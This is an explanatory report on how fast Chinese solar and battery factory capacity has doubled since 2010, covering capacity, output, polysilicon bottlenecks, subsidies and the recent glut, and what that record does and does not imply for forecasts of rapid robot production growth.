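# Solar and battery factory growth as a benchmark for how fast robot production could expand

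## What a doubling of factory capacity means, and why it is compared with robots

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are among the fastest-growing manufactured goods of the past fifteen years, and China makes most of both. According to commonly quoted figures, Chinese factory capacity for panels and battery cells doubled every two to three years between 2010 and 2025. Writers who forecast how advanced artificial intelligence would affect the economy use that record as a benchmark for robots. If robots could do most of the physical work that people now do, buyers would want a great many of them. Nobody can yet observe how fast factories could meet that demand, so forecasters look to industries that have already grown quickly.

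The boldest forecasts concern an industrial explosion, a hypothesised period of very fast physical growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes how this might happen. AI systems first direct human workers. Robots then take over the workers' jobs, including those in robot factories and their suppliers' plants, after which robots can multiply without human labour. Forethought measures the speed of this growth in doubling times, meaning how long the number of robots in the world takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. For fully automated factories, Forethought tentatively expects early doublings to take between one year and a few years, and it cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods that have doubled about every two years.

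Solar panels and batteries suit the comparison in some ways, because they are physical goods made in standard units in large factories, and their output has been counted. The International Energy Agency's briefing *The State of Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2023) put the growth of solar manufacturing at 25% a year from 2010 to 2021, a doubling about every three years. World battery output nearly doubled in 2022 alone. But a robot arm, unlike a panel, has moving parts. Each joint has a motor and usually a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades the motor's speed for force, so a robot maker depends on suppliers that a panel maker doesn't need.

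### How factories make panels and cells

Almost all solar panels use crystalline silicon, which passes through four manufacturing stages, together called the solar chain: polysilicon, wafer, cell and module. Chemical plants purify crude silicon into polysilicon. Furnaces melt the polysilicon and grow it into large single crystals, which wire saws slice into wafers little more than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Cell factories etch the wafers, diffuse other elements into them, coat them and print metal contacts on them, making cells that turn light into current. Module factories wire the cells together, seal them behind glass and add a frame and a junction box to make a module, the finished panel that customers buy.

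A battery factory mixes powders into two slurries, one for each electrode, and coats them onto metal foil. Ovens dry the coated foil, rollers press it to an even thickness, and machines wind or stack the two electrodes with a porous plastic separator between them. The factory puts the assembly into a can or pouch, fills it with a liquid electrolyte that lithium ions travel through, and seals it. Each cell then needs a slow first charge, storage, and testing before it can ship.

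### Capacity, output, stock and capital

A doubling time for "solar" may refer to any of four quantities, which can change at quite different rates in the same year.

Nameplate capacity is the most that a factory or an industry could make in a year if it ran as designed. Solar firms state it in gigawatts (GW) a year and battery firms in gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. Output is what the factories made in a year, and utilisation is output divided by nameplate capacity. *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues, 2025), the yearly survey of an autonomous solar programme within the IEA, reports world module capacity of 1,405 GW a year at the end of 2024 and output of 726 GW, a utilisation of 52%.

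Some unused capacity is normal, and utilisation in the same survey has stayed between 48% and 74% in every year with data since 1993. Overcapacity is worse, because nameplate capacity is then well above what buyers take at prices that cover costs. The solar industry had overcapacity in 2024. That December, a common type of module cost Chinese makers about 9.5 US cents a watt to produce, and the spot price was 7.8 cents.

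The stock in use is every panel now on a roof or in a field, about 2,260 GW at the end of 2024 by Masson and colleagues' count. Capacity and output are yearly rates, while the stock accumulates over decades and can keep growing fast after the factories have stopped growing. ITRPV (2026), the yearly solar roadmap from the German engineering association VDMA, puts module shipments at 703 GW in 2024 and 706 GW in 2025, and estimates that module capacity fell from about 1,500 to 1,460 GW a year. Yet the installed stock rose 31% in 2025, from 2,176 to 2,844 GW. An analyst who looked only at panels in use would calculate a doubling time of 2.6 years and miss that shipments had barely grown. IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026) gives a higher total for the stock, 2,960 GW, but comparing it with the previous year's survey gives the same doubling time.

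Forethought's robot doubling time refers to a stock, the number of robots that exist, whereas the claim about Chinese solar and battery plants refers to factory capacity. Under long, steady exponential growth, the two doubling times converge, because a stock fed by output that grows at a fixed rate ends up growing at that rate too. But solar growth has been far from steady, so the two may differ.

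Factory capital is the monetary value of the buildings and machines used for production. The factory cost per unit of capacity is the investment needed to add one unit of yearly production, measured, for example, in dollars per GW of yearly production. If that cost halves, the same investment buys twice as much capacity, so capacity can double while factory capital grows by much less.

One of Forethought's two estimates for robots is based on capital. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital it used. (The note gives both figures in billions, though the size of the sector implies trillions. The ratio is the same.) If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing could reproduce its own capital in about two years. A solar factory makes panels, while other industries supply its furnaces, saws, buildings and much of its money.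 Solar's growth is therefore evidence of how fast a big economy can move resources into one industry, but at best indirect evidence of how fast an industry could rebuild itself out of its own product.

### The formula, worked on wafers

To get a doubling time from two readings of the same quantity, one needs only the readings and the number of years between them:

doubling time = years × ln 2 / ln(end value / start value)

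Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Dividing ln(end value / start value) by ln 2 gives the number of doublings, and dividing the years by that number gives the years per doubling. An industry that grew eightfold in nine years doubled three times, once every three years.

Masson and colleagues put world solar wafer capacity in 2024 at 1,395 GW a year, 43% more than a year earlier, and wafer output at 804 GW, 18% more. At those growth rates, capacity would double in 0.693 / ln 1.43 = 1.9 years, and output in 0.693 / ln 1.18 = 4.2 years.

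Wafer makers' output rose 18%, from 682 GW in 2023 to 804 GW in 2024. Their capacity rose 43% to 1,395 GW a year, which implies that it was roughly 975 GW a year at the end of 2023. At those rates, capacity doubles in under two years and output in a little over four. The whole difference comes from utilisation, which fell from about 70% to about 58%.

A doubling time calculated from one year's growth also describes only the pace in that year. Wafer capacity grew 43% in 2024 and would have doubled by late 2025 if that pace had continued, but growth seems to have slowed. ITRPV puts capacity for polysilicon, ingots and wafers at more than 1,230 GW a year at the end of 2025, below Masson and colleagues' wafer figure for a year earlier. The two sources count differently, so the apparent decline may not be real, but that difference is unlikely to hide another year of 43% growth.

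How long an industry can keep up a given doubling time depends partly on lead time, which is the time from the decision to build a factory (or from groundbreaking, in some sources) to full production. If capacity doubles every two years and each factory takes two years to build and ramp up, firms must always have as much capacity under construction as in operation. If capacity doubles every year with the same lead time, they need three times as much under construction as in operation. With shorter lead times, they need much less under construction. In early 2023, the IEA listed a Tongwei solar factory in Yancheng, China, with a capacity of 25 GW a year, that was due to open and reach full production within the year. The same list included a 100 GWh-a-year battery factory in Debrecen, Hungary, that was due to open in 2025 and reach full production in 2028.

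Lead time also limits how quickly production can grow after a demand shock, a sudden, large rise in demand such as a war can cause. Until new factories open, firms can only run their existing ones harder. In 2024, solar module makers could have made about 64% more panels without building anything if they had run their factories at 85% utilisation, a level the IEA assumes in one of its calculations for 2030. A robot industry already running near its limit would not have this spare capacity.

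### Why the answer depends on the year, the stage and the country

The table applies the formula to Masson and colleagues' series for world module manufacturing.

| Period | Doubling time of capacity (years) | Doubling time of output (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2011–2016 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 2016–2019 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 2019–2023 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2023–2024 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 2010–2024 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

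Worldwide factory capacity doubled every two to three years on average between 2010 and 2024, as is commonly claimed. But the pace varied widely: capacity barely doubled in the five years from 2011, and grew fivefold in the four years from 2019 to 2023. A forecaster can therefore find a slow or a fast precedent by choosing which years to measure. Neither choice is dishonest in itself, but a doubling time is not very informative unless it is quoted with the years it covers.

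The doubling time also depends on which stage of the chain is measured. Wafer capacity grew by 43% in 2024 and module capacity by 27%. At those rates, wafer capacity doubles in 1.9 years and module capacity in 2.9. A panel needs all four stages, so once stockpiles run out, the stage with the least capacity limits how many panels the chain can deliver. Rapid growth at one stage may only mean that it is catching up with the others.

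Measuring capacity in GW can also overstate how much factories have expanded. Polysilicon output is measured in tonnes, which analysts convert into GW. A watt of solar cell took 5.6 grams of polysilicon in 2015 and about 2 grams by 2024, because wafers had become thinner, saws wasted less and cells had become more efficient. A plant that made the same tonnage in both years would therefore appear to have grown 2.8 times when measured in GW. Its output could supply more solar power, but the plant itself would not have expanded. Robot statistics usually count machines, so they would not include improvements in what each robot can do.

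The IEA's figures for 2022 allow a rough split between China and the rest of the world. World solar module capacity rose by nearly 40% that year, to about 640 GW a year. China accounted for 90% of the increase and 80% of the resulting total. Chinese capacity therefore grew by about 47%, a doubling time of 1.8 years, while capacity elsewhere grew by about 17%, a doubling time of about four and a half years. Because the inputs are round numbers, the doubling time for the rest of the world could easily be off by a year. Still, the world doubling time of about two years matches neither figure, and it is close to China's because most of the factories were there.

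Sources also disagree about levels in a single year. For 2022, Masson and colleagues put world module capacity at 717 GW a year and output at 379 GW, while the IEA's briefing puts capacity at 640 GW a year and output at about 260 GW. Masson and colleagues put capacity at 1,103 GW a year in 2023, which is 54% above their own 2022 figure but 72% above the IEA's. Mixing the two sources would therefore shorten the calculated doubling time from 1.6 years to 1.3.

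### Learning rates

Fast growth and falling cost tend to go together. The usual measure of the link is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production (everything the industry has ever made) doubles. With a learning rate of 26%, a product that costs $100 a unit after the industry has made 1,000 units will cost $74 after 2,000, about $55 after 4,000 and about $41 after 8,000. At this rate, halving the cost takes roughly 2.3 doublings.

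That 26% is ITRPV's learning rate for solar modules from 1976 to 2025. Forecasters of robot growth care about such rates because the same money buys more robots when they are cheaper. Forethought reasons that if robots become twice as easy to make, they will multiply twice as fast. But each doubling of cumulative production gets harder to reach as the total grows. Manufacturers had shipped a total of 3,178 GW of solar modules by the end of 2025, and at that year's pace the next doubling would take four and a half years.

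ITRPV also uses prices, because manufacturers seldom publish their costs, but prices can move differently from costs. Cumulative shipments rose by 29% in 2025, which at a learning rate of 26% should have lowered the price by about a tenth. Instead, the price rose by about a cent, to 9 cents a watt, after the Chinese authorities intervened in the market. The price a year earlier had been so low partly because manufacturers were selling at a loss, and in a learning curve based on prices, such losses look like falling costs.

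## Solar wafers, cells and modules in China, 2010 to 2026

Chinese factories made about half of the world's solar cells in 2010 and 86% of its modules in 2024. A forecaster who uses solar as a benchmark is therefore relying mostly on China's experience, and conditions there changed several times in fifteen years.

| Year | World module capacity (GW a year) | Chinese module capacity (GW a year) | Chinese module output (GW) | Doubling time of Chinese output since the row above (years) |
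|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 34 | – | about 10 | – |
| 2013 | – | – | 26 | 2.2 |
| 2016 | about 100 | – | about 54 | 2.8 |
| 2019 | about 215 | about 150 | 99 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 717 | 510–550 | about 290 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 1,405 | 1,156 | 627 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 1,430 | 1,089 | 575 | output fell |

These numbers come from several sources that count differently, so a gap of a few per cent between two rows means little. The 2010 output is the Chinese government's figure for cells. The 2013 output comes from the consultancy GTM Research, reported in Evwind's *China’s Photovoltaic Production to Double by 2017*. Output for 2016 to 2022 comes from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA), the manufacturers' trade body. The range for Chinese capacity in 2022 runs from the IEA's estimate to CPIA's. The 2024 row comes from Masson and colleagues, and the earlier world totals follow from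 their world series. The 2025 row is CPIA's, reported in TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* (2026).

Chinese output grew more than fiftyfold between 2010 and 2025, doubling every 2.6 years on average. A doubling time of two to three years is therefore accurate for output over the whole period.

China's capacity also doubled every two to three years, which can be shown even without a good Chinese figure for 2010. Doubling at that pace for fifteen years multiplies capacity by 32 to 181, so to reach 1,089 GW a year, China must have started with between 6 and 34 GW a year. The entire world had about 34 GW a year in 2010, and China's share was certainly more than a fifth, which puts its capacity within that range. If China had half, its capacity doubled every 2.5 years.

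The average covers two periods of fast growth, one of slow growth and a stop. Output had a doubling time of more than three years between 2016 and 2019. Between 2019 and 2024, the doubling times of both output and capacity were under two years. Chinese capacity fell by 5.8% in 2025.

It is less certain whether output fell by much in 2025. CPIA reports a drop of 8.4%, to 574.5 GW. GreenTech Lead's *China Solar PV Market Hits Record 317 GW in 2025* relays an estimate of about 620 GW, a drop of 1.2%. Kaizuka (2026), in slides for IEA PVPS, estimates world output at 810 GW and China's share at 80%, which would put China near 650 GW, a slight increase. CPIA's own figures are also hard to reconcile. In December 2025 it counted 514 GW of modules for January to October, up 13.5% on the year before, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years*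 (2025). If the full-year figure is on the same basis, factories made only about 60 GW in November and December together. It is more likely that CPIA changed which firms it counts. The fifteen-year doubling time stays between 2.5 and 2.6 years with any of these estimates, but the size of the 2025 decline is too uncertain to support an argument.

### European buyers and imported machines

In 2010 China installed about half a gigawatt of solar panels and made about twenty times that. Most of the customers were in Europe, where Germany, Italy and other countries had feed-in tariffs. These laws guaranteed the owner of a solar installation a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour, which in Germany lasted twenty years. Governments set the price in advance, so when panels became cheaper faster than officials expected, a solar roof became a very good investment and orders surged until the next tariff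 cut. Germany alone installed more than 7 GW in 2010. European electricity users were paying for a product that could not yet compete on cost, and Chinese manufacturers could expand to meet the demand.

Chinese firms could also buy the machinery. *Innovation and International Technology Transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2011) found that they learned to make panels mainly by buying production equipment on a competitive international market and by recruiting executives from the Chinese diaspora who had learned the trade abroad. Toolmakers in Germany, Switzerland and the United States sold furnaces, wire saws and printing machines, and some sold whole production lines and trained the staff. Chinese toolmakers later copied much of this equipment, improved it and sold it for less. By the late 2010s a Chinese panel maker could equip most of a new factory from domestic suppliers.

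Solar manufacturers could double their capacity in two years partly because other companies already knew how to build the machines and had room to build more of them. The growth rate of panel factories therefore does not show how fast the machine builders could have grown from nothing.

Local governments provided much of the rest through cheap land, tax relief, help with loans and, in some cases, the first capital. Suntech, for a time the largest panel maker in the world, started in 2001 with about $6 million that the city government of Wuxi had raised from local state-owned firms. A city that attracted a factory gained jobs and tax revenue, while any surplus of panels was a problem for the whole country. China also designated solar a strategic industry in 2010, which prompted heavy public investment, according to Grist's *China’s solar industry is losing money. The country is doubling down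 anyway*.

But cheap land and imported machines were available to hundreds of firms, and to other countries. Jonas Nahm and Edward Steinfeld argue in *Scale-up Nation* (2014) that Chinese manufacturers had their own skill in managing speed, volume and cost at once. In interviews with firms in China's wind and solar industries, they found engineers who took designs that worked in a laboratory or a small foreign plant and reworked them for mass production, substituting cheaper materials, simplifying parts and changing the process as volume rose. Foreign technology firms often came to China for this skill, so the learning went in both directions.

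The argument persuasively explains how factories started up so quickly. But interviews cannot show how much of the growth came from this skill, and firms have an interest in crediting their engineers rather than their lenders. Nahm and Steinfeld also wrote before most of the growth in the table had happened. If they are right, part of China's solar growth depended on practical manufacturing knowledge within the country, and money alone would not have bought that knowledge elsewhere as quickly.

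### The bust, and a market at home

European governments cut their feed-in tariffs for solar power from 2010 onwards, just as the factories ordered in the boom were opening. Module prices fell by more than half in two years. In 2012 the United States put duties on Chinese cells, and in 2013 the European Union agreed a minimum import price with Chinese exporters.

China's ten largest solar companies owed more than $16 billion by August 2013, according to Evwind's *Solar photovoltaic (PV) industry*, and Suntech defaulted on its bonds. Manufacturers shut much of their older, less efficient capacity that year, encouraged by the national government, which wanted fewer, more modern plants.

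Chinese output nonetheless grew about two and a half times between 2010 and 2013, so output figures alone barely show the crisis. The bust ruined shareholders and lenders, but a bankrupt firm's factory usually kept running under a new owner, or under the old one with the city's help. New construction did slow, and world capacity took almost five years to double after 2011.

Domestic buyers then replaced European customers for China's panels. The central government set a national feed-in tariff in 2011, revised it in 2013, and in May 2014 announced a goal of 70 GW of installed panels. Annual installations in China rose from half a gigawatt in 2010 to about 34 GW in 2016 and 53 GW in 2017. In 2014, GTM Research projected that Chinese panel output would double to 51 GW by 2017. By CPIA's count, output passed 51 GW in 2016.

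The home market could also shrink suddenly. On 31 May 2018 the Chinese government cut the feed-in tariff and stopped approving new subsidised solar farms for the year, because the fund that paid for them was deep in deficit. Osborne reports in *PV manufacturing capacity expansion announcements hit new records* that announcements of new factories collapsed in the second half of 2018 and recovered early in 2019.

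For roughly the first decade of the series, government programmes in Europe and then in China largely determined how fast demand grew. Factories could probably have grown faster between 2011 and 2019 than they did, so the slow growth in those years is poor evidence about the physical limits of factory building. The period after 2019, when orders were plentiful, deserves closer attention.

### New wafers, new cells and the building rush

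Two changes in the product shaped the rush that followed. Until the middle of the 2010s, most solar cells used multicrystalline wafers, sliced from blocks of silicon that had solidified in a mould. Single-crystal wafers made more efficient cells but cost more. Then diamond-coated wire made single crystals much cheaper to slice, and a Chinese programme that reserved some solar farms for high-efficiency panels created demand for the wafers. Their market share rose from about a fifth in 2015 to 90% in 2020.

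The type of cell changed next. For some years most new production lines made PERC cells, which have a reflective layer at the back to return unused light to the silicon. Their successor, TOPCon, adds an extremely thin oxide layer that reduces losses at the metal contacts. According to Masson and colleagues, PERC's market share fell from 64% in 2023 to about 20% in 2024, while TOPCon's rose from 30% to 70%.

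A manufacturer facing a change like that has a reason to build even when the industry has too many factories, because buyers are about to abandon the product its old lines make. It probably won't survive unless it converts or replaces those lines soon. Every large firm reasoned this way at about the same time, and few of them scrapped their old lines immediately. Capacity statistics for 2023 and 2024 therefore include many old lines that had little chance of running at full capacity again, and some of the measured growth was new equipment replacing lines that were still being counted.

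Wafers also became larger, which raised nameplate capacity. A square wafer 182 mm across has 20% more area than one 166 mm across, so a machine that handles the same number of wafers an hour produces about a fifth more watts. Manufacturers had to modify or replace equipment to take the bigger wafers, but the number of machines grew more slowly than capacity in gigawatts.

In the first quarter of 2020, Osborne found, firms announced more plant expansion than in any previous full year. That September China pledged to become carbon neutral by 2060, and investors became keen to fund solar. Exports were also rising, and China sold over $30 billion of solar products abroad in 2021, according to the IEA's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*. Wafer, cell and module makers kept building even though the same IEA page describes every stage of the supply chain except polysilicon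 as already oversupplied. Polysilicon was scarce, and its price had quadrupled.

The result was the fastest growth in the series. According to Masson and colleagues, world wafer output rose from 168 GW in 2020 to 682 GW in 2023, doubling every 1.5 years, and cell output rose from 181 to 644 GW, doubling every 1.6 years. China made nearly all of the wafers.

Short building times made this possible. As a rough guide, a Chinese firm needs about half a year to set up a module plant, somewhat longer for a cell plant, and up to about a year for a plant that grows crystals and slices wafers. Tongwei planned its Yancheng plant on a similar timetable. Refits can also be quick. TaiyangNews reports that TCL Solar plans to convert 20 GW of cell capacity and 25 GW of module capacity to a newer design by the end of March 2027, less than a year after it announced the project.

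If the average plant takes nine months to build and capacity is doubling every 1.7 years, firms need to have capacity under construction equal to only 36% of what they already run. With a three-year lead time, they would need to be building nearly two and a half times their existing capacity at once. Quick construction lets an industry respond to demand before the orders or financing disappear, though it does not create that demand. It also lets every competitor respond to the same demand at once, which is how the industry ended up with far more plants than it could use.

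### Why modules became cheaper

Falling costs helped the industry grow, since cheaper panels attracted more buyers. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, breaks down the change in module costs between 1980 and 2012. It expresses the cost per watt as an equation in a few measurable quantities, including module efficiency, the amount of silicon used, the price of silicon, the cost of other materials, the share of good units and plant size, and calculates how much of the change each one accounted for.

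Higher efficiency accounted for almost a quarter of the cost decline, more than any other change. Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each change to a broader cause. Public and private research and development contributed most over the whole period. After 2001, economies of scale contributed almost as much, as plants grew from a few megawatts a year to hundreds. Learning by doing, in the narrow sense of workers getting better at a repeated task, contributed less. Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the cost decline to policies that expanded the market, because higher sales funded private research and larger plants.

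The second step requires judging whether a thinner wafer counts as research or factory experience, and a different choice would change the percentages. The study also ends in 2012, before the switch to single-crystal silicon and the price collapse of 2023. But it undermines a simple reading of the learning curve, in which costs fall automatically as cumulative production grows. A robot industry could double its cumulative production without getting the same cost reduction if its plants stayed small or its designs did not improve.

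### How much did state support matter?

Estimates of Chinese support vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Jonathan Silver, who ran the US Energy Department's loan programme, told Congress in 2011 that China had extended more than $30 billion of credit to its largest solar manufacturers in the previous year. Much of that was in credit lines that firms never fully drew, and a loan is a subsidy only to the extent that the borrower pays less than a commercial lender would charge. When the US Commerce Department set anti-subsidy duties in 2012, it calculated that subsidies were worth roughly 15% of the value of Chinese cells. These rates measure the benefit to the exporter, but the department was investigating on behalf of American competitors and used its own benchmarks for what land and credit should have cost.

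A 2022 IEA study, covered in PV Tech's *'Diversification is a must'*, found that China had invested ten times as much as Europe in new solar supply capacity since 2011. China's total includes private money, though it is sometimes quoted as if it were a subsidy. Masson and colleagues attribute the overcapacity of recent years mainly to private investment.

The best support for scepticism about the role of subsidies came from *Assessing the Drivers of Regional Trends in Solar Photovoltaic Manufacturing* (2013), by Alan Goodrich and colleagues. They modelled the cost of each step in making a panel in a Chinese and an American factory, then calculated the lowest price at which each factory could earn an adequate return. The Chinese factory's price was about 23% lower. Inflation and investment risk in China offset most of the savings from cheap labour, so the advantage came mainly from scale and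 nearby suppliers, both of which an American factory could in principle have had.

Scale may itself have depended on government support. If cheap credit let Chinese firms build large plants years before a commercial bank would have lent the money, then an advantage that the model attributes to scale began with that support. *Ray of Hope?* (2023), by Ignacio Banares-Sanchez, Robin Burgess and colleagues, compared Chinese cities that adopted solar subsidies with similar cities that did not. Support for production and innovation raised output and patenting in the cities that offered it. Subsidies for installing panels had much weaker local effects, as one would expect when buyers can order panels from another city.

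The two findings are compatible. State support probably got the factories built sooner and helped decide which cities got them, and once they were built, their size and their suppliers kept their costs low. Nobody has a convincing estimate of how fast Chinese capacity would have doubled without that support. For the benchmark, it is safest to treat a doubling time of two to three years as the pace of an industry with long-term state support, since a purely commercial industry might have grown more slowly.

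### The glut since 2023

In 2024 almost half of the world's module capacity went unused, and China's module factories ran at 54% of nameplate capacity. Chinese wafer plants could make 1,349 GW a year but made 776 GW. At nameplate capacity, Chinese module factories alone could have made nearly twice what the world installed that year, which agrees with an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group quoted by Grist.

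After 2023, prices fell by 76% for polysilicon, 83% for wafers, 71% for cells and 62% for modules, according to a review by Wang Bohua, an adviser to CPIA, reported in PVTIME's *180-240GW in 2026! CPIA’s Wang Bohua Reviews 2021-2025 PV Industry, Forecasts 2026-2030* (2026). Some of the decline reflected lower costs from thinner wafers and better saws, but Masson and colleagues report that every wafer manufacturer was losing money at the prices of late 2024.

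The losses have continued since. Major Chinese solar manufacturers and polysilicon producers together lost about $4.4 billion in 2024 and almost $5.5 billion in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026). The 2025 loss was about one cent per watt of modules made in China that year, when modules sold for about nine cents a watt. Shareholders and banks were therefore covering roughly a tenth of the cost of each panel.

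Five of the largest firms (LONGi, Trina, Jinko, JA Solar and Tongwei) shed about 87,000 employees in 2024, or 31% of their workforces, according to an August 2025 Reuters review of company filings. CPIA counted more than 40 solar firms that went bankrupt, left the stock market or were acquired between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025.

Closures have done little to bring China's module capacity back in line with output. Annual capacity fell by 67 GW in 2025, but output fell proportionally more, so utilisation slipped to 53%. To run at 85% on that output, the industry would have to close about another 410 GW of annual capacity, which would take about six years at the 2025 pace. The ten largest module makers' market share also fell in 2025, from about 66% to 64% according to CPIA figures in TaiyangNews, whereas a shake-out would normally raise it.

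One reason is that the people who could close a factory often have an incentive to keep it open. The machines have no other use and sell for little second-hand, so a plant whose revenue covers wages and materials loses less by running than by standing idle. Grist reports that regional governments that invested heavily in the supply chain have been reluctant to shrink it, and that some manufacturers built factories without permits. Martin Schachinger, a German panel wholesaler, told Grist that one Chinese manufacturer he had expected to disappear five years ago was still in business.

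### Beijing's campaign against ruinous competition

Chinese officials call this kind of competition *neijuan*, or involution, a word that students first used for working ever harder to no benefit. The government first tried to slow construction by tightening its criteria for new solar factories in 2024. Tongwei and Daqo, two of the largest polysilicon producers, announced production cuts on 24 December that year. Two days later China opened a futures market in polysilicon, which lets producers fix a price in advance.

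In July 2025 the industry ministry called in 14 solar executives. The following month the leading polysilicon producers announced plans to cut production by a third, according to PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026* (2026). A few companies make most of the polysilicon, and every panel needs it, so a cut there can restrain the hundreds of firms further down the chain. GCL, one of the producers, had told Reuters of a plan for the stronger firms to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to buy and shut the weaker firms' plants.

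China made 29.6% less polysilicon in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier, the first decline since 2013, and wafer output fell for the first time since 2009. By January 2026 monthly polysilicon output had fallen to about 102,000 tonnes, with less than 85,000 expected for February, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). New orders had stopped because wafer makers were using up their stocks. Two leading wafer manufacturers were running at 50% and 46% of capacity.

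Beijing also ended export tax rebates for solar products on 1 April 2026. Wang welcomed the change because it pushes firms to compete on quality, pv magazine (2026) reports. It also raised exporters' costs, and JA Solar named it among the reasons for its expected loss of 2.4 to 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to forecasts collected in *Top Chinese PV players’ combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (Xiao, 2026). LONGi expected to lose 3.4 to 3.8 billion yuan and Tongwei 4.8 to 5.4 billion.

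Module prices have risen 10% to 30% from their 2025 levels, according to the IEA, but more than 90% of the major Chinese manufacturers still report losses. A shrinking home market has made the campaign harder. China installed 315 GW in 2025, helped by a rush to finish projects before a deadline, and CPIA expects only 180 to 240 GW in 2026. LONGi attributes part of its losses to that drop and to limited grid capacity for new solar power. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) describes a similar change in a growing number of countries, where permits and grid connections now limit installation more than panel prices do.

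In September 2026 the government turned to new standards on energy use and cost accounting, which are meant to curb sales below cost and speed up mergers, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). A rule against selling below cost needs an agreed definition of cost, which is awkward because costs can differ so much between new and old plants. Companies have kept announcing factories. Grist reports that China's capacity could double again if they built all of them.

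## Polysilicon, the slowest stage of solar manufacturing to build

Module prices rose by about 20% in 2021 because polysilicon was scarce, even though the other three stages of the solar chain had spare capacity. Polysilicon plants take longer to build than other solar factories, and too few were ready. Reducers might hold up robot production in a similar way, so it matters whether a slow stage permanently lowers an industry's growth or only delays it.

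### How a plant purifies silicon

Polysilicon production starts with quartz. An arc furnace heats the quartz with coal, charcoal or wood chips to about 1,700°C, and the carbon removes the oxygen. This leaves crude silicon that is a little over 98% pure. A solar cell needs far purer material, with at most about one foreign atom in a million. More than 90% of polysilicon comes from the Siemens process, according to the IEA's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022). The process turns the crude silicon into a liquid, distils it, and then turns it back into a solid.

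The plant first grinds the crude silicon and reacts it with hydrogen chloride at around 300°C. This produces trichlorosilane, a compound of silicon, hydrogen and chlorine that boils at about 32°C. Most impurities form compounds with different boiling points, so a series of tall distillation columns can remove them. Operators then feed the purified vapour, mixed with hydrogen, into a reactor that holds thin silicon rods. An electric current heats the rods to roughly 1,100°C, and the vapour breaks down on their surface and deposits silicon. After several days the rods are thick enough for workers to remove and break into chunks.

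Much of the silicon in the vapour leaves the reactor in a hot mixture of gases instead of settling on the rods. The factory must separate these gases, convert them back into trichlorosilane and reuse them. Some are flammable or corrosive, so the factory needs the safety systems of a large chemical plant.

Making polysilicon also takes a lot of electricity, because the rods must stay hot for days while the reactor walls stay cool. The IEA estimates that it took roughly 50 kWh per kilogram in 2021, down from more than 70 kWh ten years earlier. At that rate, a plant that makes 100,000 tonnes a year draws about 570 MW continuously, more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

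A single reactor makes between 150 and 700 tonnes of polysilicon a year. Panels used about 3 grams per watt in 2021, so the largest reactors could each supply around 230 MW of panels a year. The reactors at a plant share distillation columns, gas recovery and a grid connection, and most of this must be in place before the first reactor can run, even if the producer adds the others one by one. A module maker, by contrast, can start with a 50 MW assembly line and buy another when orders arrive.

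Producers have an alternative, the fluidised-bed reactor, which uses less electricity. But it produces silicon of lower purity, costs more to build and is difficult to scale up.

### Lead time and investment

The table compares the four stages at the end of 2021, using the IEA's figures.

| Stage | World capacity (GW a year) | Lead time | Largest plant's share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
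| Polysilicon | 220–250 | 12–40 months | 14% |
| Wafers | over 360 | usually shorter than for polysilicon | 14% |
| Cells | about 410 | 3–12 months in most countries | 8% |
| Modules | 460 | 3–12 months in most countries | 4% |

These lead times run from a project's announcement to its opening, and polysilicon plants then take a long time to reach full production. China builds the plants fastest. Projects in Europe and the United States take much longer, mainly because of permits, land purchases and slower construction. An industry that doubles every two years grows more than threefold in 40 months, the longest lead time in the table.

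Polysilicon plants also need more investment. By 2021 companies had invested almost $100 billion in solar factories worldwide, nearly 70% of it in polysilicon, ingots and wafers. Module assembly needs only modest investment and limited technical knowledge, so 38 countries had some assembly capacity. Module factories provided 46% of solar manufacturing jobs, while polysilicon plants provided 4%. A polysilicon producer therefore commits a large sum, mostly to equipment, well before it knows what price its product will sell for.

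### The shortage of the mid-2000s

Annual solar installations doubled between 2003 and 2004, and rose another 30% in 2005. Polysilicon producers in Europe, the United States and Japan, which had until then sold mainly to chip makers, needed another two to four years to expand. The spot price climbed from around $30 a kilogram in 2003 to almost $400 in 2008. Solar cells took more than 7 grams of polysilicon per watt in those years, so at the peak price the silicon alone cost about $3 a watt. Many panel makers had long-term contracts at much lower prices, so the spot price overstates what the industry paid on average.

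Most of the new supply arrived years after demand jumped in 2004. The IEA dates investment by the year a plant opens, and by that measure polysilicon investment rose rapidly from 2008 and peaked in 2011.

The shortage slowed solar installation in 2005 and 2006, but demand for panels still grew twentyfold between 2005 and 2011, doubling every 1.4 years. Manufacturers cut the polysilicon in each watt by a factor of more than six between 2004 and 2020, so the same tonnage made about 12% more watts each year. At that rate, the output from a given tonnage would double in six years. A twentyfold increase would still have required roughly ten times as much polysilicon, minus whatever was saved by using thin-film panels, which contain none. Using less polysilicon per watt helped for a while, but most of the growth depended on new plants.

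Those plants left the industry with about 50% overcapacity after 2011, and the price eventually fell below $10 a kilogram. Chinese firms kept building anyway, expanding twice as fast as the rest of the world between 2010 and 2015. Producers in Japan, South Korea and the United States closed plants or cut them back. The surplus lasted until 2020.

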